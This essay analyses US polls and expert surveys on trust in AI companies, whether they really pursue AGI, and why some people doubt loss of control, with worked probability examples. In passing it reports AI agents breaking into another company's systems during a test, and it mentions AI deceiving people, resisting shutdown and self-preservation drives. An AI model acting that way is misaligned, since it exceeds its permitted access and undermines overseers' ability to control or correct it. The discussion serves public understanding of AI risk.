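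The evidence that AI company leaders believe their own warnings about AGI's dangers is more mixed than the evidence that they mean to build it. The years when Altman softened his warnings look somewhat like bluffing, and the largest clear sacrifice came from an employee. No company has yet kept a finished, profitable model off the market for a year while a rival sold a similar one. Even doing that might not prove a company takes the dangers seriously, because it could still use the model internally to speed up its own research.

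## What the public thinks AI companies want

Most Americans believe AI companies want power and want to replace workers, and most also believe they want to advance science. Few trust the companies to act responsibly. Pollsters don't seem to have asked people directly whether the companies are trying to build AGI, so it's unclear how many doubt it.

### Three ways to doubt a company

Someone who says they don't believe an AI company could be doubting any of three things:

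- **its goodwill**, because they think it would put its own profits or power ahead of other people's interests
- **its technical claims**, because they think its AI can't do what it says, or won't be able to soon
- **its goal**, because they think it isn't really trying to build AGI

A person can have any one of these doubts without the others. You might think that OpenAI is greedy, but that its models are as good as it says and that it is racing to build AGI. You might think that Anthropic's staff are decent people who are trying to build AGI but badly overrate their own models. Or you might like a company and its products but think "AGI" is only an advertising slogan.

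Most polls about AI companies measure whether people think the companies mean well. A few give indirect evidence about whether people believe the companies' technical claims, and hardly any cover whether people think the companies are trying to build AGI.

### Motives for promoting AI

In May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 American adults whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI for each of four purposes. The table shows the share who said yes.

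| Purpose | All adults | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 86% | 77% | 75% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 86% | 74% | 74% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% | 68% | 73% | 78% |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% | 63% | 70% | 72% |

Respondents judged each purpose separately, so many must have thought the companies had both selfish and helpful motives. If 78% said the companies wanted power and 71% said they wanted scientific progress, at least 49% said both. The same calculation gives a minimum of 50% to 54% within each ideological group. Even among liberals, the most suspicious group, more than half said both.

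Liberals were more likely than conservatives to attribute the two selfish motives to AI companies and less likely to attribute the two helpful ones. The gaps were 9 to 12 points. With samples of this size, chance could produce a gap of about 7 points, so the differences are probably real.

Conservatives answered all four questions similarly, with between 72% and 78% saying yes to each. They may think that AI companies want all of these things, as many businesses would, or they may have tended to say yes regardless of the question, which a yes-or-no format without a "not sure" option encourages. Liberals' yes answers ranged from 63% to 86%, which is harder to explain by a tendency to say yes.

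CBS News described power and replacing workers as "top motives" in its article on the poll, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). More people said yes to these than to the others, but respondents did not rank the motives. Someone who thinks a company cares mainly about curing cancer and a little about power would have said yes to both.

The poll also provides little evidence about AGI, because the question was about encouraging AI's *use*. A company can encourage every office in the country to use its chatbot without trying to build anything more capable. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "power" meant. It could mean a large market share, influence over Congress or control of a superintelligence.

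The answer about replacing workers comes closest to a belief about AGI, because OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Many of the 78% may well believe that the companies want machines that can do almost any job. But others may be thinking of call centre workers and copywriters, whom employers could replace with systems much less capable than AGI.

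### Trust in the companies

Americans have not always trusted technology companies least to develop AI. In January 2019, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, reported that Americans trusted the US military and universities most to build it, and trusted technology companies more than the government (GovAI, 2019).

By 2023, after ChatGPT's release, trust in AI companies was low. The Sentience Institute found that 23% of American adults trusted AI companies to put safety over profits, and 27% trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of current and future versions. The first question was about goodwill, but the second was at least partly about competence, since a well-meaning company could still lose control of its AI.

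In the same research, 63% supported a ban on AGI that is smarter than humans. Their support doesn't show that they believe companies are building it, since people can support a ban on human cloning without thinking that anyone is about to clone a human.

Trust has not recovered much since then. In a February survey of 5,119 adults for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly and 67% distrusted the government, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Companies still do slightly better than the government, as they did in 2019, but a majority now distrusts each.

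Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but slightly above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans remained the most trusting political group, but their trust fell from 41% to 35%.

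Gallup asked about businesses in general, which would include a bank that uses AI to turn down loan applications. A person could distrust the bank but think well of the company that made the AI. The Gallup and Sentience Institute figures therefore don't form a single trend, even though they look alike.

Young adults' answers also depend on the question. Gallup found that their trust had fallen sharply, but in the CBS News poll 71% of people under 30 said that AI companies were promoting AI to gain power, compared with 81% of those aged 45 to 64. They were also less likely than the oldest respondents to say that the companies wanted to advance science (65% against 79%). Young people may have been less likely to agree with any motive CBS News proposed, which would make them look less suspicious than they are.

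### Trust in their leaders

In August 2026, CNBC published a poll of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 that asked whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that most respondents distrusted all nine executives on the list. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, was the most distrusted, at 81%. TechSpot reports that 31% trusted Sam Altman, 30% Elon Musk, 29% Mark Zuckerberg, 26% Sundar Pichai of Google and 24% Dario Amodei.

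The shares who trust and distrust Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg add up to 100% for each man, so the published results have no category for people who don't know who these men are, although there must be many. In a January 2026 poll by Morning Consult for the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), 44% had no opinion of Altman and 18% had none of Zuckerberg. Among those with an opinion, 47% viewed Altman favourably and 40% viewed Zuckerberg favourably.

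A respondent who has never heard of Amodei and has to choose between "trust" and "don't trust" will sensibly choose "don't trust". This probably explains some of Amodei's low score, so the poll is poor evidence that young people trust him less than Musk. Nearly everyone has heard of Musk, so more of the distrust of him is likely to be genuine.

Neither CNBC nor Morning Consult asked in its poll whether AI company leaders mean what they say about AGI. Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) comes closest. It reports that 56% of computer science professors at top American research universities thought AI company leaders were "extremely" or "somewhat" disingenuous in calling for regulation. But a professor could have given that answer because he thought the leaders wanted rules that would hold back their rivals in a real race to AGI, so the result doesn't show doubt that the companies mean to build it.

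### Whether people think AI is exaggerated

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that in June 2025, 21% of U.S. adults thought people had made AI a bigger deal than it really is. Another 36% thought people had made it a smaller deal, 36% thought people had described it about right, and 5% had heard nothing about AI. If most people thought AI companies were exaggerating, we would expect most to say that AI had been made a bigger deal than it is.

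Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that she wanted to ask this because she felt "a little saturated" with headlines about AI. She took the 21% as a sign that people accept there is "something real to this". Her reading is reasonable, but people could accept that without believing the companies.

The full wording of Pew's question, printed in the survey's results (Pew Research Center, 2025), doesn't specify who has made AI a bigger or smaller deal than it is. Respondents could have been thinking of companies, journalists, politicians or relatives. The summary of Yam's interview describes the answers as opinions of media coverage, which is one natural interpretation, but the question doesn't mention the media.

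The question also doesn't specify which aspect of AI respondents should judge. A teacher who thinks AI is ruining her pupils' ability to write, and that nobody is taking this seriously, would say AI has been made a smaller deal than it is, even if she regards talk of AGI as nonsense.

More recent polls suggest the same thing. In March 2026, 51% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said it was developing more slowly. People who believed exaggerated promises and then saw them fail should be in the 8%, though people who never believed the promises wouldn't be.

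A February poll by YouGov (2026) found that most Americans think companies are investing too much in AI, and that 58% have little or no trust in AI. Some may expect the money to be wasted because the technology won't work as promised. Others may fear that it will work and take their jobs. The poll doesn't distinguish between these groups, though they disagree about what AI companies can do.

Only a minority of people seem to dismiss AI outright as hype. This is compatible with YouGov's finding that people expect AI to be only slightly better at particular jobs in ten years, because a person can think today's AI matters enormously without expecting it to improve much.

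### What people say in their own words

Open-ended answers show which of these opinions people bring up themselves. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interview 1,184 American adults. The first question was what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. All were YouGov panel members who had agreed to chat with an AI, and YouGov warns that they don't represent the country. People who strongly dislike AI were probably less likely to take part.

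Almost a third (32%) talked about corporate responsibility, mostly in negative terms, and 20% talked about long-term threats to humanity. One woman aged 25 to 34 didn't want the companies involved in regulation because "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits". Another woman, aged 55 or over, believed in AI's medical uses and said it was already writing its own code, but she didn't want Musk or Altman deciding how her government should act.

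People mention the companies much less when they aren't prompted to. In June 2025, Pew asked 1,515 people who thought AI posed high risks to society for their main reason. Only 2% cited general distrust of technology companies, while 9% said AI might take over and 8% said people lacked control over it. Pew also asked for only one main reason, while YouGov's conversations could cover many topics. Distrust of AI companies is widespread, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason people find AI dangerous.

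Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) is based on spoken answers that 1,087 American adults recorded in March and April. Most had little to say about particular AI companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. Those with opinions talked about ethics, privacy and whether a company put profit before the public good.

Slingshot also read respondents two of Musk's warnings, including that AI is a "fundamental existential risk", and asked whether they trusted him to manage the danger. Most didn't. Several pointed out that he was warning about AI while building it. Critics raise the same puzzle about Altman and Amodei. It gives people a reason to dismiss the danger only if they conclude that Musk doesn't believe his warnings. They could instead conclude that he believes them and is reckless.

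### The question that pollsters haven't asked

The research company Public First ran the nearest thing to a poll on whether companies are pursuing AGI. It found that 44% of Americans did not know that leading AI companies aimed to create a superintelligence, and that 23% thought trying to create one was a good idea.

The 44% figure is useful, but it measures awareness, so it would include someone who has often heard Altman talk about superintelligence and thinks he is bluffing. Public First also treated the companies' stated goal as a fact, as did the Future of Life Institute in 2025 when it told respondents what the companies were working on. Neither survey can show how many people think the companies don't really have that goal.

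A pollster could fill the gap with a question like this:

> Some people think that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are really trying to build AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as skilled humans. Other people think that the companies are not really trying to build this, whatever they say in public. Which is closer to your view?
>
> - They are really trying to build it
> - They are not really trying to build it
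> - I have thought about this, but I'm not sure
> - I hadn't thought about this before

The wording avoids the term "AGI" and offers two opposed views, which guards against people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. The pollster should put each view first for a random half of the sample, in case people favour whichever they read first. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of more than about 4 or 5 points between the halves would show that the order matters.

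A survey question about whether AI companies want to build AGI should not offer "they are only trying to make money" as the alternative. The CBS News poll shows that people readily credit AI companies with several motives at once, and someone who thinks OpenAI wants AGI because it would make money would have no good answer to choose.

Everyone should then get three more questions, whatever they said to the first:

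| What it measures | Question |
|---|---|
| Belief in current technical claims | Do these companies make their AI sound more capable than it is, less capable, or about as capable as it is? |
| Belief that they can succeed | If these companies tried as hard as they could, how likely is it that they would build such AI by 2040? |
| Trust in their goodwill | How much do you trust these companies to put safety ahead of profits? |

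The question about exaggeration is close to Pew's but specifies who is exaggerating. The trust question resembles the Sentience Institute's, which would allow a rough comparison with 2023. Asking every respondent all the questions would show how often the doubts occur together. Suppose 30% say that the companies aren't really trying to build AGI. If most of them also think AGI by 2040 is very unlikely, they may believe that no sensible company would attempt it. If most think it quite likely, they must have another reason to doubt the companies.

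The pollster should first ask people to describe in their own words what the biggest AI companies are trying to build. The main question suggests the idea of AGI to respondents, so only an earlier, open question can show how many already had it in mind.

The last answer option may be the most important. Since so many people have no opinion of Altman and can't tell AI companies apart, a large share will probably say that they have never thought about what the companies are trying to build. Without that option, many of them would guess, and the pollster could easily mistake their guesses for suspicion.

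## Why some people find loss of control implausible

In polls from 2026, 45% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 84% of voters agreed with a statement that losing control of AI is a serious risk that Congress should address. The figures differ partly because they measure different opinions. People who rejected the danger in 2023 mostly wrote that other problems mattered more, that AI wouldn't cause extinction, or that it wasn't a threat yet. Few wrote that humans would always control it. AI researchers are also divided, partly for the same reasons.

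### Possible, likely, worrying or in need of rules

Someone can think a disaster is unlikely and still worry about it and want rules to prevent it, just as most people who buy smoke alarms don't expect a fire.

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens about nine ways the human race might end. Only 10% said it was impossible for AI to end humanity, while 44% said it was at least somewhat likely and 46% were at least somewhat concerned about it. Likelihood and concern differed more for an act of God, which 62% thought at least somewhat likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about, perhaps because some believers expect such an end without dreading it.

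Later polls have usually covered only one or two of these opinions. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 American adults in October. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating AI, polled 1,007 likely voters in June for its *AI Toplines* (2026).

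| Opinion | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It is likely that AI will destroy humanity | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 45% |
| Concerned that AI will reduce human oversight of decisions | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 80% |
| AI should be more regulated | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 75% |
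| Losing control is a serious risk, and Congress should address it | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 84% |

The two figures for likelihood are 26 points apart, and the higher one doesn't look reliable. Android Central reports that in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 63% thought AI was likely to become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, but 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must have given both answers. Both could be true, since people can lose control of something less intelligent than they are, but some respondents were probably agreeing with whatever they read.

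Naming a cause can also make people more concerned. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race when asked without any mention of causes. Later in the poll, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. A quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, so answering "somewhat concerned" doesn't always indicate much worry.

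The figure for AI stayed the same when YouGov changed what came before the question. An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults had asked about extinction straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". The second poll did not ask that question first, and 46% were still concerned. The share had fallen to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, but was back at 45% in YouGov's 2026 poll. So Americans are about as concerned as they were three years ago, although AI is far more capable.

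People's estimates of the risk vary widely. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Someone who says 15% can consistently consider extinction possible, unlikely and worrying.

### Why 84% isn't the share who believe in the risk

The first part of the AI Policy Institute's statement was that as AI becomes more powerful, "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems", and the second was that Congress should ensure that somebody addresses this risk. Respondents could agree, disagree or say they weren't sure, but they couldn't answer the parts separately.

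The 84% who agreed may not all believe in the risk. Logically, people should agree only if they accept both parts of the statement, but few people answer surveys that strictly. Someone who has no idea whether AI could escape control, but wants Congress to monitor it, would probably agree. Disagreeing might feel like telling Congress to ignore a danger.

Many people want AI regulated even when they haven't been told about any risk. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of adults in a randomly recruited panel thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 75% wanted more regulation and 45% were concerned about extinction, so at least 30% wanted more regulation but weren't concerned about extinction. They may have been thinking of deepfakes or jobs.

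The format probably raised agreement further. Before the statement, respondents had answered six questions about AI safety rules, two of which mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The statement also came without a counterargument. When the AI Policy Institute gave arguments for and against a formal safety review of advanced models, support was 65%, though that proposal was more specific.

In the same poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". That doesn't show they fear losing control either, because someone who thinks AI will always be easy to switch off has no reason to object to a switch.

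The AI Policy Institute could measure belief in the risk by showing a random third of its sample only the claim about risk, another third only the demand for action, and the rest both. If 55% agreed with the claim and 85% with the demand, most of the agreement with the combined statement would have come from the demand.

### The reasons people gave in 2023

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". When Rethink Priorities (2023) polled Americans about the statement in early June, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

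The best evidence on why people disagreed comes from a follow-up study, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The researchers recruited 1,101 American adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They asked whether participants agreed with the statement and why, then analyzed the answers of the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted the comments into themes, and a second reviewed and recoded them. A comment could have several themes, but the researchers counted only those it stated explicitly.

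The last column of the table shows which of the five premises behind warnings about loss of control, if any, each reason challenges.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Premise it challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% | None |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | None in particular; it rejects the outcome |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | AGI could come soon enough to matter |
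| AI will be under our control | 8.8% | AGI may be hard to control, or efforts may fail |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | None |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% | Usually that AGI is possible |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | None; it explains why other people worry |

Most people who disagreed did not write down an objection to a particular premise of the argument. Only the "not yet", "control" and "not capable" comments contain one, and together they make up at most 35% of the answers.

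The statement probably prompted many of the comments about other priorities, because it invited a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". That person could accept all five premises and still think the comparison was exaggerated. Others brought up climate change, which the statement didn't mention. Respondents younger than the median were more likely to cite other priorities (43.3%) than older ones (27.8%).

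In the "not yet" comments, many people treated AI's present weakness as enough to show that nobody needed to worry now, which Rethink Priorities thought might surprise readers concerned about AI safety. One respondent complained, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages", and concluded that dangerous AI wasn't close. Another had written a paper on the dangers of AI in 1984 and was still waiting 39 years later. AI's present weakness is enough reason not to worry now only if AI will stay weak for a long time, which is a belief about timelines, or if people will be able to fix the problem quickly once it appears, which is a belief about control.

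People who expected humans to stay in control mostly argued that AI does only what its programmers tell it to do. One cited the filters that stop chatbots producing illegal or sexual content as proof that companies control exactly what their AI does. Another, who admitted not understanding AI well, asked why nobody could simply shut the computer off. A smaller number accepted that AI could be dangerous but expected regulation to keep it under control.

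Several of the "not capable" comments were about consciousness or emotion. One person thought an AI that feels nothing would have no reason to take over. But Carlsmith's version of the argument requires only that a system makes plans and understands what it would gain from power, not that it enjoys having power.

### Why company motives are missing

None of the themes concerned what AI companies want, which suggests that few respondents brought it up. Rethink Priorities created a separate theme for the objection that AI has no physical body, which only two respondents raised, so it would probably have created one for company motives if even a handful had written that the companies were bluffing.

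More people may have doubted the companies than said so. The statement didn't mention the companies, and respondents had to give only a brief explanation. Someone who wrote "not yet" may have believed this partly because they thought nobody was seriously trying to build AGI. As Rethink Priorities warned, people can't always identify their real reasons, and they may invent a sensible one when asked. The 342 also didn't include anyone who distrusted the companies but agreed with the statement.

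### Whether people would give the same reasons now

The 2023 study is better evidence of the kinds of reasons people have than of how common each one is. Rethink Priorities didn't weight the sample to match the country's population, and half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger. The study is also more than three years old, and some of the reasons have weakened more than others since then.

"Other priorities" seems to be the reason that has lasted best. In April 2023, only 4% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. In Jain's 2026 poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Another 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI, leaving about 2% who thought extinction likely and did name it. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though its importance had risen more than that of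 any other issue over the past year.

Of these reasons, "not yet" depends most on the state of the technology. Someone who judged AI by Siri in 2023 might judge it differently after AI has solved famous problems in mathematics. But Americans expect AI to improve only slightly at particular jobs over the next decade, so many could still give this reason.

It is less clear whether people are still as confident about control. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under half of Americans could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could accurately judge its ability to stop people from shutting it down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI does only what its makers intend. Pollsters would have to ask again to learn whether the break-in changed many minds.

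The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that fewer than 30% of Americans think generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision. This doubt could make a takeover seem far-fetched, but it could also be a reason to worry, because AI that makes bad decisions is dangerous if people stop supervising it.

### What AI researchers estimated

AI researchers know more about the technology but disagree just as widely. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts gave researchers one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

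| What would cause the outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. But respondents gave it a higher probability, much as YouGov's respondents worried more about nuclear weapons ending humanity than about humanity ending. Mentioning a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but that exaggerates the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median that far, and the mean rose by only about 3 points.

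The median also doesn't show how much researchers disagreed. The middle 90% of their answers to the first version of the question ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from only 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' answers probably reflect published surveys, so someone who asks a chatbot for the odds will wrongly get the impression that researchers have reached a consensus.

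Answers depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, when asked almost the same question before the event, gave a median in the 40% to 60% range. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that experts have no consensus on how likely loss of control is.

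Like the public, researchers were more likely to want action than to expect disaster. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. After reading a short argument that a capable system with the wrong goals would try to preserve itself and gain resources, 86% said the problem it described was at least moderately important.

### The dispute over the questions

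Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

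His point about the assumption is correct for some questions but not for the most widely reported result. AI Impacts told researchers to assume that such machines would exist before asking how good or bad the effects would be. The three extinction questions did not include that assumption, so a respondent who thought AGI was impossible could answer 0%. When respondents had to make the assumption, the median probability they gave for an "extremely bad" outcome was also 5%.

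His doubt that the researchers analyzed the question carefully is more damaging, because careful estimates shouldn't have given the narrower outcome a higher probability. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. One of the three versions gave loss of control as a general mechanism but didn't describe the steps.

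Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Some critics also suspected bias because AI Impacts had received money from groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on AI risk. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. She is right that the question is worth asking, because a survey can show that many researchers take the danger seriously even if their percentages are rough guesses. Those guesses still don't measure how great the danger is.

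Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suggested that senior people with full inboxes were less likely to reply to the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts confirmed that highly cited researchers took part less often, but those who did weren't noticeably less worried. Among respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was 48% among those who had worked in their field for 20 years or more.

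### Whether sceptical researchers know the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements, several of which resemble the reasons the public gave in 2023. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

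| Statement | Researchers who agreed | Similar reason from the public |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | Not yet |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | Under our control |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | Not capable |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | No extinction |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | – |

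The shares aren't comparable with those for the public, because Field supplied the statements, while Rethink Priorities' respondents had to think of their own reasons. But they show that some people who know a lot about AI also have doubts about timing and control. The first and last rows imply that at least 19% of Field's respondents agreed both that AGI is too far off to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Some of them may have been thinking of disasters that don't require AGI.

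Respondents fell into two broad groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. People who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always switch AI off, while those who wanted it never to be built tended to disagree. Either view could have led to the other. Someone who thinks AI is easy to control has little reason to delay it, and someone who badly wants AGI has a motive to think it will be easy to control.

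Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It means that systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

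The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group had only about 25 people, and it probably included a disproportionate share of safety researchers, whom Field recruited mainly through an AI safety fellowship. If ten of the 25 were safety researchers who all disagreed with the statement, then about 27% of the other 15 agreed, and the gap without the safety researchers would be roughly half as large.

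People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so worry could lead to familiarity rather than the other way round. Field had respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology, and their opinions barely changed. This is only weak evidence against the idea that ignorance explains the scepticism, because a few minutes' reading doesn't make anyone familiar with a subject, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey.

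About half the respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, more than twice as many as knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Many of them had evidently come across the idea, or thought of it themselves, without learning its name.

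## How doubt about AI companies changes the judgement

Someone who thinks AI companies are bluffing about AGI has reason to think loss of control is less likely, but not by much unless they also expect nobody else to build it. Someone who thinks the companies are careless has reason to think loss of control is more likely. In focus groups in summer 2026, warnings from company leaders persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives, while an account of a real break-in by AI agents made the danger plausible to both. Those tests varied several things at once, and nobody seems to have tested the same warning about loss of control from different speakers.

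### Three steps to loss of control

The effect of a doubt depends on which step of the argument it changes. Numbers make this easier to see, though all the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 0.6 chance that AGI is feasible, a 0.9 chance that someone builds it if it is, and a 0.1 chance that it escapes human control if someone builds it. The risk is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 5.4%

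A listener who thinks the companies are bluffing might put 0.3 for the middle step instead, which gives a risk of 1.8%, a third of the original.

But 0.3 is probably too low, because competition to automate office work could produce AGI even if no company were aiming at it. Suppose there is a 57% chance of this happening if nobody builds AGI on purpose. The probability of the middle step is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.57, or about 0.7, and the risk is 4.2%, so doubting the companies' aims lowers the risk by less than a quarter.

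The reason for the doubt matters too. Some people may think the companies are bluffing because they believe AGI is impossible, or nearly so. If they assign 0.1 to feasibility and 0.3 to the middle step, their estimate of the risk is only 0.3%. Most of that fall comes from their opinion of the technology, so evidence that the companies are sincere wouldn't change their minds much.

### Doubts that raise the risk

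Distrust can also change the last step, the chance of escape. A company that cuts corners on testing or hides problems from regulators is more likely to lose control of what it builds. If a listener thinks the companies mean to build AGI but are careless, and so doubles the chance of escape to 0.2, the overall risk doubles to 10.8%.

| What the listener thinks | Feasible | Built if feasible | Escapes if built | Risk |
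|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies mean what they say | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.4% |
| They are bluffing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8% |
| They are bluffing, but competition may produce AGI anyway | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 4.2% |
| They mean it and are careless | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10.8% |
| They are bluffing and careless, and competition may produce AGI anyway | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.4% |

Surprisingly, the listener in the last row should be more worried than the listener in the first row, despite believing less of what the companies say. Even someone who thinks well of the companies' safety teams might reason this way, because a company that builds AGI by accident probably hasn't prepared for it.

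Distrust can also lead people to fear that a company will keep control of its AI and use it to dominate everyone else. Some of the 78% of Americans who told CBS News and YouGov in May that AI companies promote AI to give themselves more power may have this fear. Such domination would be a disaster, but it isn't loss of control in the usual sense, because some humans would still command the AI. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans in September 2026 which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. A campaigner who attacks the companies' motives may therefore persuade people that AI is dangerous without making loss of control seem any more plausible.

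### What a company leader's warning is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows why a warning from an interested party should move people so little. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it isn't)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. A speaker with nothing to gain would give the warning with a probability of 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it weren't. The warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 4 to 19, or about 17%. Now suppose the speaker runs an AI company, and the listener thinks he would give the warning with a probability of 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.7 if it weren't. The warning is then only about 1.14 times as likely if the danger is real, so the listener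 ends at about 6%.

A listener might put the probability of a warning without danger at 0.7, because warnings can help to sell AI. But Paul Keary, who runs a consultancy for executives, told Axios that some executives think the warnings reflect real concern. A listener who agrees will choose a lower number, but perhaps not much lower, because a sincere person can be wrong. If a frightened leader would warn with a probability of 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.5 when it isn't, a warning raises the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to only about 9%.

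Hearing the same warning from more leaders doesn't raise the listener's estimate much either. Three warnings at the 0.8/0.7 ratio would raise it from 5% to about 7% if each leader had decided independently. They probably didn't, since they have similar investors and read each other's statements, so the estimate should be between 6% and 7%.

Repeating a warning may even make it less convincing. Serazio compares the alarm of September 2026 with that of March 2023, when Musk and others called for a moratorium on more powerful AI. A listener who remembers the earlier alarm may conclude that people in the industry issue warnings no matter what is happening. That is a reasonable judgement about the speakers, but it gives the listener less reason to dismiss the danger, because many of the warnings were about systems that nobody had built yet.

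By the same arithmetic, a distrustful listener should discount reassurance, so people who dismiss Altman's warnings as marketing have no good reason to find his optimism comforting. If a leader would stay calm with a probability of 0.2 when the danger is real and 0.3 when it isn't, hearing calm words should lower a listener's estimate of the risk only from 5% to 3.4%.

### Whether distrustful people worry less

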